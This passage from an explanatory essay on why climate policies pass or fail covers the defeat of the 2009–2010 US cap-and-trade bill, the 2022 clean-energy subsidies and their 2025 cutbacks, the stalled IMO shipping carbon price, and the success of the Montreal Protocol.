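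Free riding explains well why most small countries do little and why no treaty has made them do much more. But some countries do far more than their own gain justifies while others do less. Free riding explains this difference poorly, and domestic politics seems more likely to explain it.

The two explanations are also connected. A steelmaker that expects to pay the European charge anyway has less to lose from a carbon price at home, and may stop lobbying against one. Border charges might work mainly by weakening opposition inside exporting countries. They would help most where exporters lead that opposition, and much less in a country like the United States, where coal and oil producers with large domestic markets have fought climate laws.

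## The American climate bill of 2009 and 2010

The United States came closest to a national limit on greenhouse gases with the American Clean Energy and Security Act, usually called the Waxman-Markey bill after the two Democrats who wrote it. It would have cut the emissions it covered to 17 percent below their 2005 level by 2020 and to 83 percent below that level by 2050. The House of Representatives passed it on 26 June 2009. The Senate worked on its own version for another year, then dropped it on 22 July 2010 without a vote.

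The bill relied on cap and trade. Each year the government would issue a fixed number of permits, each good for one tonne of emissions. Firms could buy and sell them, so the permits would put a price on carbon much as a tax does.

### $175 per household

The Congressional Budget Office's *The Estimated Costs to Households* (2009) put the bill's net cost in 2020 at $22 billion, or about $175 per household. That was 0.2 percent of after-tax income, before counting any benefit from a cooler climate. The poorest fifth of households would gain about $40 a year because of rebates, while the other four groups, from poorer to richer, would pay $40, $235, $340 and $245.

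Households would first pay about $890 each in higher prices, mostly because firms would pass on the cost of permits. But the permits were worth about $91 billion a year, and $85 billion of that would return to Americans through rebates, public spending and company profits. Opponents often left this money out. The office of John Boehner, who led the House Republicans, claimed a cost of more than $3,000 per household, based on a 2007 MIT study of other proposals. One of the study's researchers wrote to complain, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *New EPA and CBO Estimates Refute Claims*.

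The cost would have grown as the cap tightened. In later testimony, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the bill would reduce output by 1 to 3.5 percent in 2050, when the economy would be two and a half times as large as in 2009.

### Who would lose, and what the bill offered them

Some workers and investors would have lost far more than $175. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to have little effect on total employment, but thought job losses would fall on relatively few households and their communities. In the House, 44 Democrats voted against the bill, which would have failed if four of its supporters had switched sides. Inside Climate News' *U.S. Climate Bill Squeaks Through the House* (2009) links those Democrats' votes to worries about farming and about states in the South and Midwest that relied on coal power.

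The sponsors tried to win support by offering free permits. In 2020 the government would have given away 83 percent of all permits. This need not weaken the cap, because a factory that can sell its free permits still has a reason to cut emissions. Suppose it receives a permit to emit one tonne, worth the $28 that the Congressional Budget Office expected for 2020, and can avoid that tonne for $20. It gains $8 by making the cut and selling the permit.

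Critics called the free permits a giveaway to industry. The economist Robert Stavins disagreed in Grist's *The wonderful politics of cap-and-trade*, where he worked out who would ultimately benefit. Electricity distributors, for example, would have to pass the value of their permits on to customers. By his count, private industry would keep about 17 percent of the value between 2012 and 2050. Earlier studies had estimated that 13 percent would fully compensate the owners of coal, oil and gas producers, and that 21 percent would cover energy producers and power companies together.

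Manufacturers facing foreign competition qualified for free permits if their industry's energy costs were above 5 percent of output, and investors took this into account. Meng (2016), in *Using a Free Permit Rule to Forecast the Marginal Abatement Cost*, compared firms on either side of that threshold and estimated that the bill would have raised the share value of firms just above it by 7 to 9 percentage points relative to firms just below.

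On average, the bill would have come close to compensating shareholders. It would have done much less for workers, since only 0.8 percent of the permits were to fund worker assistance and job training. A senator from a coal state has to consider miners, who can vote, as well as mine owners.

### What lobbying did to the odds

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14 percent of all recorded federal lobbying in 2009 and 2010. Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) tried to measure the effect in *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy*. They used share prices to infer whether the bill would hurt a company, rather than relying on the company's own statements.

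They used a betting market in which a contract paid out if the United States passed a cap-and-trade law by the end of 2010. The price of the contract gave the odds of passage day by day. For each firm, they then estimated an equation of the form

share return = γ × change in the odds + normal market movements

where γ is the share of its value that the firm would gain or lose if the bill became law. Suppose the odds fall by 10 percentage points and a coal company's shares rise 1 percent more than the market would lead one to expect. A 10-point fall in the odds is then worth 1 percent to the company, so certain passage would cost it 10 percent of its value.

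They then matched these gains and losses to lobbying records. Firms with more to gain or lose had spent more on lobbying. Gabbatiss (2019) reports in *Lobbying against key US climate regulation 'cost society $60bn', study finds* that the expected losers included Marathon Oil, Boeing, Ford and Walmart. General Electric and the utility PG&E were among the expected winners that spent the most.

Finally, Meng and Rode modeled how firms on each side spend money to change the bill's chances. They found that firms that stood to lose from the bill got more influence per dollar than firms that stood to gain. Lobbying cut the bill's chance of passing from 55 percent to 42 percent, according to *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*, from EPIC, the University of Chicago's energy institute. The emissions that the bill would have prevented would do an estimated $467 billion of damage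 worldwide, so the 13-point drop in its chances amounts to about $60 billion of expected damage, or about $85 for each dollar of lobbying.

The share-price part of the method is ingenious, but the betting market behind it was tiny. Meng (2014) counted 143 traders and $190,000 in total trades in *Forecasting the Cost to Firms of Climate Policy using Prediction Markets*, an earlier paper using the same market. Two traders were responsible for a large part of the volume. Still, the odds moved sensibly with political news, and his estimates changed little when he left out the days when those two traded.

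The 13 points are less certain, because they come from a model of a contest that took place only once and depend heavily on the losers having lobbied more effectively. EPIC reports that the winners spent more in total, so if a dollar had bought the same influence on both sides, lobbying would have helped the bill. Meng and Rode couldn't establish why the losers were more effective, but suggest that they may have organised more easily or had better information. In his 2014 paper, Meng had found no statistically significant difference between winners and losers in the returns to lobbying. Kang, who studied lobbying on American energy policy, found that spending has only a very small effect on whether a policy passes, although even that can repay a firm with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake.

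Firms seem to have lobbied in proportion to what they stood to gain or lose. It is still unclear whether their lobbying lowered the bill's chances by 13 percentage points or by much less.

### Why the winners couldn't just pay off the losers

Meng estimated that the bill would have cost publicly listed firms a total of $150 billion, about 1 percent of their value. The climate damage it would have prevented was worth three times as much. Meng and Rode suggest giving more free permits to the bill's strongest opponents, which would in effect have been a side payment. But side payments have a weakness that larger payments may not fix.

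A company can sue if another company breaks a contract with it, but nobody can hold a government to a promise in the same way, because a later government can change the law. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Daron Acemoglu, 2003) argues that societies often keep policies that make them poorer for this reason, since those who hold power can't commit themselves, or their successors, not to use it.

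One of the four firms in the earlier clean-air example would have to pay $50 million a year, or $1 billion over 20 years. If the government promises to reimburse the firm each year, but there is a 1 in 10 chance each year after the first that a new government will end the payments for good and keep the law, the firm can expect to receive only about $440 million. A new government would be tempted to stop paying because by then the firm may have closed its old plants and have little left to fight for. The government could instead pay the full $1 billion at the start, but then the firm could take the money and lobby for repeal.

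The free permits in Waxman-Markey had the same weakness, since they would have been issued over more than 20 years. *The Political Coase Theorem*, a laboratory test, supports the general argument. Groups whose members had more ways to make binding commitments generally reached better outcomes.

Compensation is even harder to arrange when people don't know whether they will need it. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991) showed in *Resistance to Reform* that a majority can vote down a reform that would benefit a majority, even if every voter is rational and doesn't mind risk. The table gives their example for 100 voters, with dollar amounts added.

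| Voters | Result if the reform passes | What each expects before the vote | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 in growing industries | All gain $200 | A gain of $200 | Yes |
| 60 in other industries | 20 gain $200 and 40 lose $200 | A loss of $67 | No |

The reform would leave 60 people better off and raise total income by $4,000. But none of the 60 voters in the second row knows which 20 of them will gain. Each has a one in three chance of gaining $200 and a two in three chance of losing it, so all of them vote no and the reform fails by 60 votes to 40.

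The winners could promise to share their gains. If each of the 60 eventual winners paid $140, the 40 losers could receive $210 each and everyone would be better off. But after the reform, the winners would be a majority and could each save $140 by voting to cancel the payments, so voters who foresee this will still vote no.

Uncertainty can also lead voters to accept a reform that turns out to hurt most of them. They will discover that mistake and can reverse it, but if they reject a reform, they don't find out whether it would have helped them. Fernandez and Rodrik point to South Korea, Chile and Turkey, where businesses opposed freer trade until authoritarian governments imposed it, then became its strongest defenders.

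*Resistance to Reform* (Ciccone, 2004), a comment on their paper, showed that uncertainty doesn't have to favour the status quo. Once a reform passes, some people move into the industries it helps. Having paid the cost of moving, they vote to keep the reform and can become part of its majority.

Fernandez and Rodrik's argument fits workers and voters in the Waxman-Markey debate better than it fits large companies. Investors could tell many of the winning firms from the losing ones. A machinist in Ohio had no similar way to tell whether the new jobs would be there, and heard cost estimates ranging from $80 to more than $3,000 per household.

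### Other reasons the bill failed

Even by Meng and Rode's estimate, the bill would have had a 45 percent chance of failing if nobody had lobbied, so there must have been obstacles other than lobbying.

The recession can't fully explain why the climate bill failed. Unemployment reached 10 percent in October 2009, which made it a bad time to raise energy prices, but Congress passed President Obama's health care law in March 2010, during the same slump. Obama also put the health bill first, and it used up much of the time when Democrats had the votes.

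Opponents can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. The Democrats lost their sixtieth seat in January 2010, when the Republican Scott Brown won the election to replace the late Edward Kennedy. Lindsey Graham, the only Republican helping to write the Senate bill, withdrew in April. Grist's *Lessons from climate fight* (2010) blames the Senate, and Legal Planet's *The New Yorker on Climate Legislation* (2010) concludes that only a miracle could have got the bill through.

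A rough calculation supports them. About 83 percent of the House Democrats who voted backed the bill, as did about 5 percent of the Republicans. If senators had voted in the same proportions after Brown's election, the bill would have received about 51 votes, a majority but nine short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster.

**Party polarisation.** The gap between Democratic and Republican voters' views of the climate threat doubled between 2001 and 2010, from about 25 percentage points, according to Legal Planet's *The Death of Climate Legislation Revisited* (2013). The political scientist Theda Skocpol examined the bill's defeat in *Naming the Problem* (2013). Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* describes the main obstacle as a network of ideological donors, think tanks and media outlets that had gained more influence over Republicans than business had.

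**Weak public pressure.** According to Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation*, Skocpol also faulted environmental groups for putting their effort into bargaining with companies and legislators in Washington. Free riding among the bill's many beneficiaries may explain why there was so little public pressure for it.

Concentrated losses explain the Democratic votes against the bill better than the Republican ones. The Democrats who opposed it came largely from places that stood to lose a lot. Only 8 of the 176 Republicans who voted supported it. If local losses had decided their votes, many more from districts without much coal or heavy industry should have done so. Party loyalty and ideology explain the Republican opposition better, although they overlap with concentrated losses where donors own fossil fuel companies, as the Koch brothers did.

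Free riding between countries may also have contributed to the bill's defeat. The last tonne cut in 2020 would have cost $28, and the conventional estimate of the damage a tonne does to the United States is $22 today. The estimate was much lower in 2010, when a group of federal agencies put the damage to the whole world at $21 a tonne and attributed 7 to 23 percent of that to the United States. On those figures, the country would have lost by making many of the cuts alone. Meng also notes that the bill's prospects suffered when the Copenhagen climate conference failed to produce a binding treaty in December 2009. The defeat is therefore not a clear example of a country rejecting a policy that would have paid for itself, though it does look like one under the higher damage estimates published since.

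### From a carbon price to subsidies

After the bill's defeat, Obama turned to regulation by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which he could introduce and his successor could undo without a new law. Meng argues in *Political lobbying and climate policy* that the lack of a climate law made it easier for the first Trump administration to dismantle Obama's limits on power stations.

When Democrats next controlled both houses of Congress, they dropped the carbon price. The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 instead offered tax credits for wind and solar farms, batteries, nuclear plants, electric cars and factories that make clean equipment. The official estimate for its energy and climate measures was about $370 billion over ten years. Most of the credits had no limit on their total cost, and later estimates were much higher.

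Subsidies are politically the reverse of a carbon price, because their benefits are concentrated and their costs are spread widely. A company building a battery factory may collect hundreds of millions of dollars, while few taxpayers will ever notice their share of the cost. The economic drawback is that a subsidy for clean power doesn't charge anyone for burning coal or give people much reason to use less energy.

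Democrats passed the law under a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority. The Senate was split 50–50, so the law needed the vote of every Democratic senator, including Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state. In a 2010 campaign advertisement, Manchin had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill. In 2022 he helped write the subsidies and voted for them, after winning concessions for oil and gas. The vice president broke the tie, and no Republican in either house voted for the law.

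### Did the new winners protect the law?

The law's supporters hoped it would survive a change of government because so many companies and towns would depend on it, much as Ciccone's model suggests. Most of the new factory investment went to Republican-held districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits.

Almost all of them then voted to cut back the credits in a law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. The law also extended large tax cuts, which the savings from the credits helped to pay for. For most of these members, opposing their party's main bill would have been a greater political risk than losing a factory.

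The cuts were uneven, though. Car buyers lost the credit for electric cars after September 2025, and homeowners lost the one for rooftop solar at the end of that year. Developers of wind and solar farms could keep their credit if they started construction by 4 July 2026 or had the project running by the end of 2027. Projects already operating kept their credits. Nuclear power, geothermal energy and grid batteries remained eligible into the 2030s, and Congress extended the credit for biofuels and increased the one for captured carbon used to extract oil.

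Olson's theory would predict roughly this order. Millions of households, each with a small stake, lost their credits first, while organised producers won delays or exemptions. But carmakers, who are also a concentrated interest, couldn't save the credit for electric cars. Republicans' preferences among industries also mattered. Oil companies and corn growers gained, while wind developers, whom Trump had attacked for years, did badly.

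Timing may also have mattered. Less than three years separated the two laws, and many of the planned factories had not opened, so they had no workers to write to Congress. The 2025 law largely spared investments already made but withdrew money for those that might have followed, which protected the policy's existing beneficiaries more than the policy itself.

Regulation has fared worse. In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for limiting emissions from vehicles, and opponents sued. The 2022 law's only direct charge on emissions was a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations, which Congress had already postponed until 2034. By late 2026 the deadline for starting wind and solar projects had passed, and the United States still had no national carbon price.

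## The carbon price for shipping, 2023 to 2026

Ships on international voyages produce about 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions, and countries' pledges under the Paris Agreement don't cover those emissions. One UN agency, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), makes the rules for the whole industry. In 2023 its member states set a goal of net-zero emissions by or around 2050. They then designed a carbon price and approved it in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16. They put off adopting it that October and again in December 2026.

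Shipping lacks several of the obstacles that have weakened climate treaties. Countries can inspect foreign ships in their ports, so an owner who registers a ship in a country that ignores the rules may still have to follow them, much as a country outside Nordhaus's climate club would still face its tariff. A company that buys expensive clean fuel alone loses customers to cheaper ships, but owners have less to fear from a charge that their rivals also pay, because the industry can pass much of the cost on in freight rates.

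The IMO can also settle disagreements by voting, which the annual climate conferences can't. According to the IMO, an amendment to its pollution treaty needs the support of two thirds of the parties that vote yes or no. The amendment then normally binds every party that hasn't formally objected. This is much like voting on a tax, so free riding should matter much less than it did under Kyoto or Paris.

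### Two targets and two prices

The plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, would cover ocean-going ships over 5,000 gross tonnes. The IMO (2025) estimates that these emit 85 percent of the carbon dioxide from international shipping. Each ship would report how much greenhouse gas it emits per unit of energy, counting emissions from both making and burning the fuel. The average today is 93.3 grams per megajoule.

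The ship would then compare its figure with two targets that would tighten every year. For each tonne it emitted above the easier target, it would have to buy a "remedial unit" for $380, or use a surplus unit it had saved or bought from a cleaner ship. For each tonne between the easier and the harder target, it would pay $100. A ship that did better than the harder target would earn surplus units, which it could sell or save.

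*Q&A* (Gabbatiss, 2025) gives the targets and prices. The table shows the resulting bill for a ship that emits 1,000 tonnes a year and keeps burning average fuel. The 2035 column is based on unchanged prices, although the IMO planned to review them.

| | 2028 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| **Easier target** | 4% below today's average | 30% below |
| **Harder target** | 17% below | 43% below |
| **Charge at $380 a tonne** | $15,200, on 40 tonnes | $114,000, on 300 tonnes |
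| **Charge at $100 a tonne** | $13,000, on 130 tonnes | $13,000, on 130 tonnes |
| **Average charge per tonne emitted** | $28 | $127 |

In 2028 there would be no charge on the ship's other 830 tonnes. But each of the first 40 tonnes it cut would save $380, so a cleaner fuel that avoided a tonne for $250 would be worth buying only until the ship met the easier target.

The payments would go into a fund that rewards ships for using fuels with almost no emissions and helps poor countries and small islands with the transition. Researchers at University College London (UCL) expected the fund to raise $11–12 billion a year at first. They doubted this would be enough, because the rewards alone might cost $12–24 billion a year in the early 2030s.

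### What the charge would add to freight

The IMO commissioned UN Trade and Development, the UN's trade agency, to compare several possible policies. The assessment found that all of them would raise shipping costs and reduce world output, before counting any benefit from a cooler climate. Output would fall least under a levy of $150 to $300 a tonne with the money going to the poorest countries and small islands. Brazil called some of the results nonsensical.

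Producing and burning a tonne of ordinary ship fuel releases about 3.75 tonnes of greenhouse gases. At $28 per tonne of emissions, the 2028 charge would add about $105 to the price of a tonne of fuel. Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026) lists that price at $669 in Rotterdam and $863 in Singapore, so the increase would be 12 to 16 percent. If fuel is half the cost of a voyage, freight rates would rise by 6 to 8 percent. If freight is 5 percent of the price of the goods on board, the goods would cost roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percent more.

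Three percent of world emissions is about 1.6 billion tonnes. If all large ships carried on as before and paid the charge, they would owe less than $40 billion in 2028, or under 0.04 percent of world output. Owners would switch to cleaner fuel only where that was cheaper than paying, so the true cost should be lower. For 2035, the same calculation gives about 0.16 percent of today's world output.

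The effects vary widely around these averages. Freight is a much bigger part of the price of soybeans or iron ore than of telephones, and remote islands import most of what they use. Some exporters of bulky goods therefore had reason to worry about a charge that would be trivial for the world as a whole.

### From a levy on every tonne to a compromise

Pacific island states had wanted a levy on all emissions, with no free allowance. They asked for at least $150 a tonne, the European Union (EU) proposed $100, and the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents more than 80 percent of commercial ships, proposed $20. By April 2025 more than 60 countries supported some kind of levy. China, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and South Africa preferred a fuel standard with tradable credits. Sixteen countries that shared this preference argued that a levy would harm developing countries' exports and raise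 food prices.

Gabbatiss reports that the Swiss Commodity Trading Association thought the levy's supporters probably had enough votes to win. But the delegates wanted broader agreement, so they took up a proposal from Singapore that kept the tradable credits and added a second target to raise more money. UCL estimated that under this compromise, shipping's emissions in 2030 would be only 10 percent below their 2008 level, short of the IMO's own goal of at least 20 percent.

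The compromise won over China, India and Brazil, but the oil producers still opposed it. On 11 April, Saudi Arabia called for a vote. 63 countries approved the framework and 16 voted against it, including Russia and the United Arab Emirates. About 25 abstained, including Pacific states whose ministers called the deal "too little, too late", according to Riviera. The United States had walked out of the talks earlier in the week.

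### The campaign against adoption

The April vote approved only a draft, and the rules needed a second vote in October to become binding. In August, four members of President Trump's cabinet issued a joint statement calling the framework a global carbon tax on Americans by an unaccountable UN body. They also argued that its fuel standards would benefit China (PortNews, 2025). The IMO disputes the word "tax" because ships would pay only for emissions above the targets, and the money would go to shipping and poorer countries instead of national treasuries.

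On 10 October the administration listed the penalties it was considering for countries that backed the framework, including port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Nine diplomats described the private pressure to Friedman, Bearak and Smialek for *Trump officials accused of bullying tactics to kill a climate measure*. American officials told an Asian ambassador that his country's sailors would no longer be allowed ashore in American ports, and warned Caribbean diplomats that they might be barred from the United States. Secretary of State Marco Rubio telephoned governments himself to threaten financial penalties. Eight European sources gave a similar account to E&E News for *US accused of threatening EU diplomats in bid to kill shipping rules*.

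The White House and the State Department denied making personal threats, but they did not deny derailing the deal. The State Department acknowledged working with Saudi Arabia to do it. Washington had published its threats against countries, so only the personal threats are in dispute. In AFP's *UN regulator says shipping still wants to decarbonize* (2025), Arsenio Dominguez, the IMO's Secretary-General, said he had never experienced such a meeting in 28 years.

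On 17 October, before the vote on adoption, Saudi Arabia called a vote on adjourning for a year. The motion needed only a simple majority and passed by 57 to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Argus' *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing* (2025). Chris Wright, the American energy secretary, said he had personally spoken to officials in about 20 countries. The motion would have failed if four of its supporters had switched sides, so the threats may well have decided the result.

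The US threats can't explain every vote, though. According to CIMAC, an association of engine makers, China and India voted for the delay after supporting the framework in April, and Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained. Threats about visas or sailors' shore leave are unlikely to have moved China. Greece has one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and *US Threatens Visa Curbs, Sanctions For Nations That Back IMO Emissions Plan* (Shakil and Baertlein, 2025) reports that some of the biggest oil tanker companies had expressed "grave concerns" about the plan. The law firm King & Spalding describes another objection, that the plan would give the IMO's staff too much discretion.

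The framework might have failed even without the adjournment. If all 49 countries that opposed the delay had voted to adopt it, 25 votes against would have been enough to deny them a two-thirds majority. Some of the 57 countries that voted for the delay may have wanted only more time, so we can't count them all as opponents. Only the 108 parties to the relevant part of the treaty could vote on adoption, so at least 19 of the 127 countries that took part in the October vote could not have voted.

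Even if the framework's supporters had won that vote, a third of the parties, or parties with half of the world's shipping tonnage, could still have stopped the amendment by objecting during a period of at least ten months after adoption. The Maritime Executive reports that supporters worried about winning without enough authority. The United States had also tried to change the procedure so that silence would no longer count as acceptance, according to Renewable Matter.

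### December 2026

A year later, at talks in September 2026, 38 of the countries that spoke still wanted to keep the carbon price and the money it would raise, while 17, mostly oil producers, opposed it (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). But the November working group didn't agree on a text. Several delegations argued that the treaty didn't allow compulsory payments, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026). On 30 November the IMO extended its ordinary committee meeting into the day it had reserved for a vote on adoption, so there would be no vote that week.

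That meeting ended on 4 December, less than two weeks after the Antalya summit, without a vote on the framework. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new text. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes two main changes. The new rules would start with a single target and later split it into two, but the outline doesn't set the date or the levels. A company that missed its target could invest in clean shipping projects instead of paying into the fund, and might earn a return on them. A group that included Saudi Arabia and Iraq proposed this investment option. A delegate told Carbon Brief that companies would choose the most profitable projects, so small islands would benefit last.

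Talks on the new text resume in April 2027. The rules could take effect in 2029 at the earliest, and ships would then have to comply from 2030, two years later than planned. The outline may fail too, since nobody knows whether it has enough votes to pass.

The oil producers, joined by Liberia, which has one of the largest ship registries, say that a carbon price would raise transport costs and hurt remote economies most. The United States rejects any compulsory price and proposes voluntary rewards, which would also go to ships running on liquefied natural gas, according to MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026). The EU, Norway and the Pacific states reply that nobody will invest in clean fuel without a firm price. Most of these states also have no oil exports to protect, though Norway is a large exporter. Tuvalu, which considered even the original framework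 a compromise, now talks of going to the International Court of Justice.

Shipowners mainly want one predictable set of rules. The International Chamber of Shipping says uncertainty is holding up billions of dollars of investment, and it wants an IMO measure to replace regional carbon charges so that ships don't pay twice for the same emissions. But Schuler (2026) reports in *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay* that 107 shipping organisations asked governments during the talks for an alternative that drew on the competing proposals. They seem to care more about having a rule than about how strict it is.

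Dominguez defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would find it harder to write the guidelines, certify fuels and implement the rules (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). He has a point, because the IMO has no inspectors of its own and relies on governments to enforce its rules. But supporters had already given up the levy for the sake of unity, and then, at least for now, the two-target system, without getting the opponents' consent. A government that wants no carbon price has little reason to agree to a weaker one if refusing brings another delay.

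### Threats can turn supporters into free riders

Ordinary free riding explains little of this. Opponents wanted nobody to pay. They were not hoping that only other countries' ships would pay, because the charge would apply to ships of every flag.

But the American threats created a free-rider problem among the supporters. Suppose the framework is worth $50 million to a small country, and there is a 1 in 20 chance that the country's vote decides the outcome. Voting yes is then worth $2.5 million to it on average. A threat of $5 million in port fees is enough to change its vote, even though losing the framework would cost it ten times as much. Each country would like the others to resist the threats, and if enough of them reason this way, the framework fails even though a majority favours it. The United States also loses little by making the threats, since it has to carry them out only if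 they don't work.

The oil exporters are a good example of concentrated interests blocking a shared solution. Ships run almost entirely on oil, and the fund would have compensated poor countries and small islands, but would not have compensated exporters for lost sales. The United States is a less clear example, because a charge of under 0.04 percent of world output hardly explains threats of sanctions against friendly governments. Gas exports and domestic politics each explain part of the motive. Friedman and colleagues report that State Department officials saw the shipping fee as a winnable battle that would excite Trump.

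The size of the blocking minority depends on who would have voted. Headcounts of speakers are weak evidence, and the chairman of the American Federal Maritime Commission claims that a minority of enthusiasts had drowned out a silent majority. If only the countries that spoke in September had voted, each in line with its speech, the framework would have passed with 69 percent. Three more votes against would have defeated it. On that count, the search for unity gave the 17 opponents a veto that the IMO's voting rules would have narrowly denied them.

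The supporters can still act without the opponents. The EU already has its own fuel standard for ships, and other governments could set conditions for ships that use their ports. Such measures would cover fewer voyages than a global one and leave shipowners facing different rules in different places, which they dread. That might lead more of them to press for a global price.

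## The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 succeeded where the climate treaties and the shipping plan have so far failed. Its members phased out the main chemicals that thin the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts and harms crops. Every country in the United Nations has ratified the treaty.

The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, insulating foam and electronics. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift upwards and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. A tonne of CFCs, like a tonne of carbon dioxide, does the same harm wherever it enters the air, so every country could free ride.

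*Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007) describes how Americans, who used nearly half the world's CFCs, reacted first. Shoppers cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and the government banned most CFC sprays in 1978. Most European governments did little. Then in 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 percent since 1957. When countries met in Montreal two years later, the United States wanted a 95 percent cut in CFCs and the European Community wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50 percent cut by 1998.

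### What the United States stood to gain

Sunstein compared the American government's estimates for the Montreal Protocol with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol based on work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. The figures are totals for the United States over many decades, in billions of dollars (1985 dollars for Montreal, 1990 dollars for Kyoto).

| | Benefits | Costs | Net gain |
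|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal, all members comply** | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| **Montreal, United States acts alone** | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| **Kyoto, all members comply** | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| **Kyoto, United States acts alone** | 0 | 325 | −325 |

On these figures, the United States would gain $65 for every dollar it spent on cutting CFCs, even if no other country acted. The benefits come mostly from preventing millions of skin cancer deaths by 2165, and they depend on giving a lot of weight to people not yet born. The figures come from the Environmental Protection Agency, which favoured strict controls. But even if the agency overstated the benefits of acting alone fiftyfold, they would still exceed the costs.

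The Kyoto figures are less certain. The cost could have ranged from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries traded permits, and the zero in the last row is an assumption. Damage estimates have also risen since. Sunstein claims only that American officials saw the two treaties roughly this way.

The world is a privileged group when one country would gain from solving a shared problem even if it paid the whole cost itself. In the ozone case, this was true of only part of the work. The table shows how much of the ozone layer the government expected to disappear.

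| | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| **No controls** | 15.7% | 50% |
| **United States acts alone** | 10.4% | 49% |
| **All members comply** | 1.9% | 1.2% |

If the United States had acted alone, it would have delayed the destruction of the ozone layer by a few decades, but growing use of ozone-depleting chemicals elsewhere would still have destroyed it. The other countries' cuts were worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States, so it had a strong reason to bring them into the treaty.

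National costs and benefits don't explain every government's position. Ozone loss also put Britons at risk of skin cancer, yet their government led the opposition to strict controls. Sunstein attributes this to the influence of Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a British company that was one of the largest CFC producers. This looks more like a concentrated interest blocking action than like free riding.

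Washington was also divided. The White House budget office resisted deep cuts until a study by the president's economic advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, mentions two pieces of luck. President Reagan, who had twice had skin cancers removed, overruled opponents in his own administration. Britain had just given up the presidency of the European Community, so Germany, Denmark and Belgium, which all supported controls, led the Community's negotiators.

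### Trade bans, payments and tighter limits

The treaty bans members from trading CFCs, or products that contain them, with countries outside it. A country that stayed out could keep using CFCs, but it could not sell members refrigerators that contained them.

This turned joining into an assurance game, as in Nordhaus's climate club, because staying out cost more with every country that joined. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point, after which the market left for outsiders was so small that they had little choice but to join. The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 countries with two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the group was large from the start.

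The ban was also a believable threat. Without it, CFC factories could have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' cuts, so members had their own reason to enforce it. According to Barrett, they had never needed to enforce it by 2008.

The threat was weaker against a country with a large market of its own. India was planning to expand its production and use of CFCs and at first refused to join. In 1990 the members agreed on a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

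Rich countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund by July 2007. That is about a thousandth of the $2.2 trillion the United States alone had expected to gain from other countries' cuts. Each donor's share follows the scale the United Nations uses for its own budget, which leaves donors less room to haggle or hold back.

Developing countries also got more time. They could increase their use of CFCs up to a limit for ten years before they had to cut back. But they had to reach the same end point as rich countries, whereas Kyoto set no limits for them.

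The members kept tightening the rules. In 1990 they replaced the 50 percent cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996. By 1998 they had revised the treaty seven times. If they can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most rich and most developing members can tighten the limits on any chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds every member. The annual climate conferences have no such rule. Adding a new chemical to the ozone treaty requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

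### Why DuPont changed sides

A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, the American firm DuPont, had almost a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. It fought regulation for a decade, then supported a worldwide limit in September 1986.

Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's Money in the Air* (1997) that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of the aerosol ban, while their European rivals kept selling CFCs for sprays. CFC prices had barely kept up with inflation for more than ten years. The likely substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and making them would take advanced engineering and hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont could expect fewer competitors.

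No customer would pay ten times as much for a substitute while ordinary CFCs were still on sale. A law that applied only in the United States might again have shifted sales to the Europeans. DuPont therefore needed one rule for everybody, and said in its 1986 statement that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective". The higher price was a smaller problem for the companies that bought CFCs than it might seem. If the CFCs in a $500 refrigerator cost $1, a substitute at ten times the price would add $9, or less than 2 percent, to the price of the refrigerator.

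DuPont also had motives other than money. Its own scientists had concluded in 1986 that growing CFC production would deplete the ozone layer, and the company expected strict American rules if it did nothing. It also had little to lose, because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

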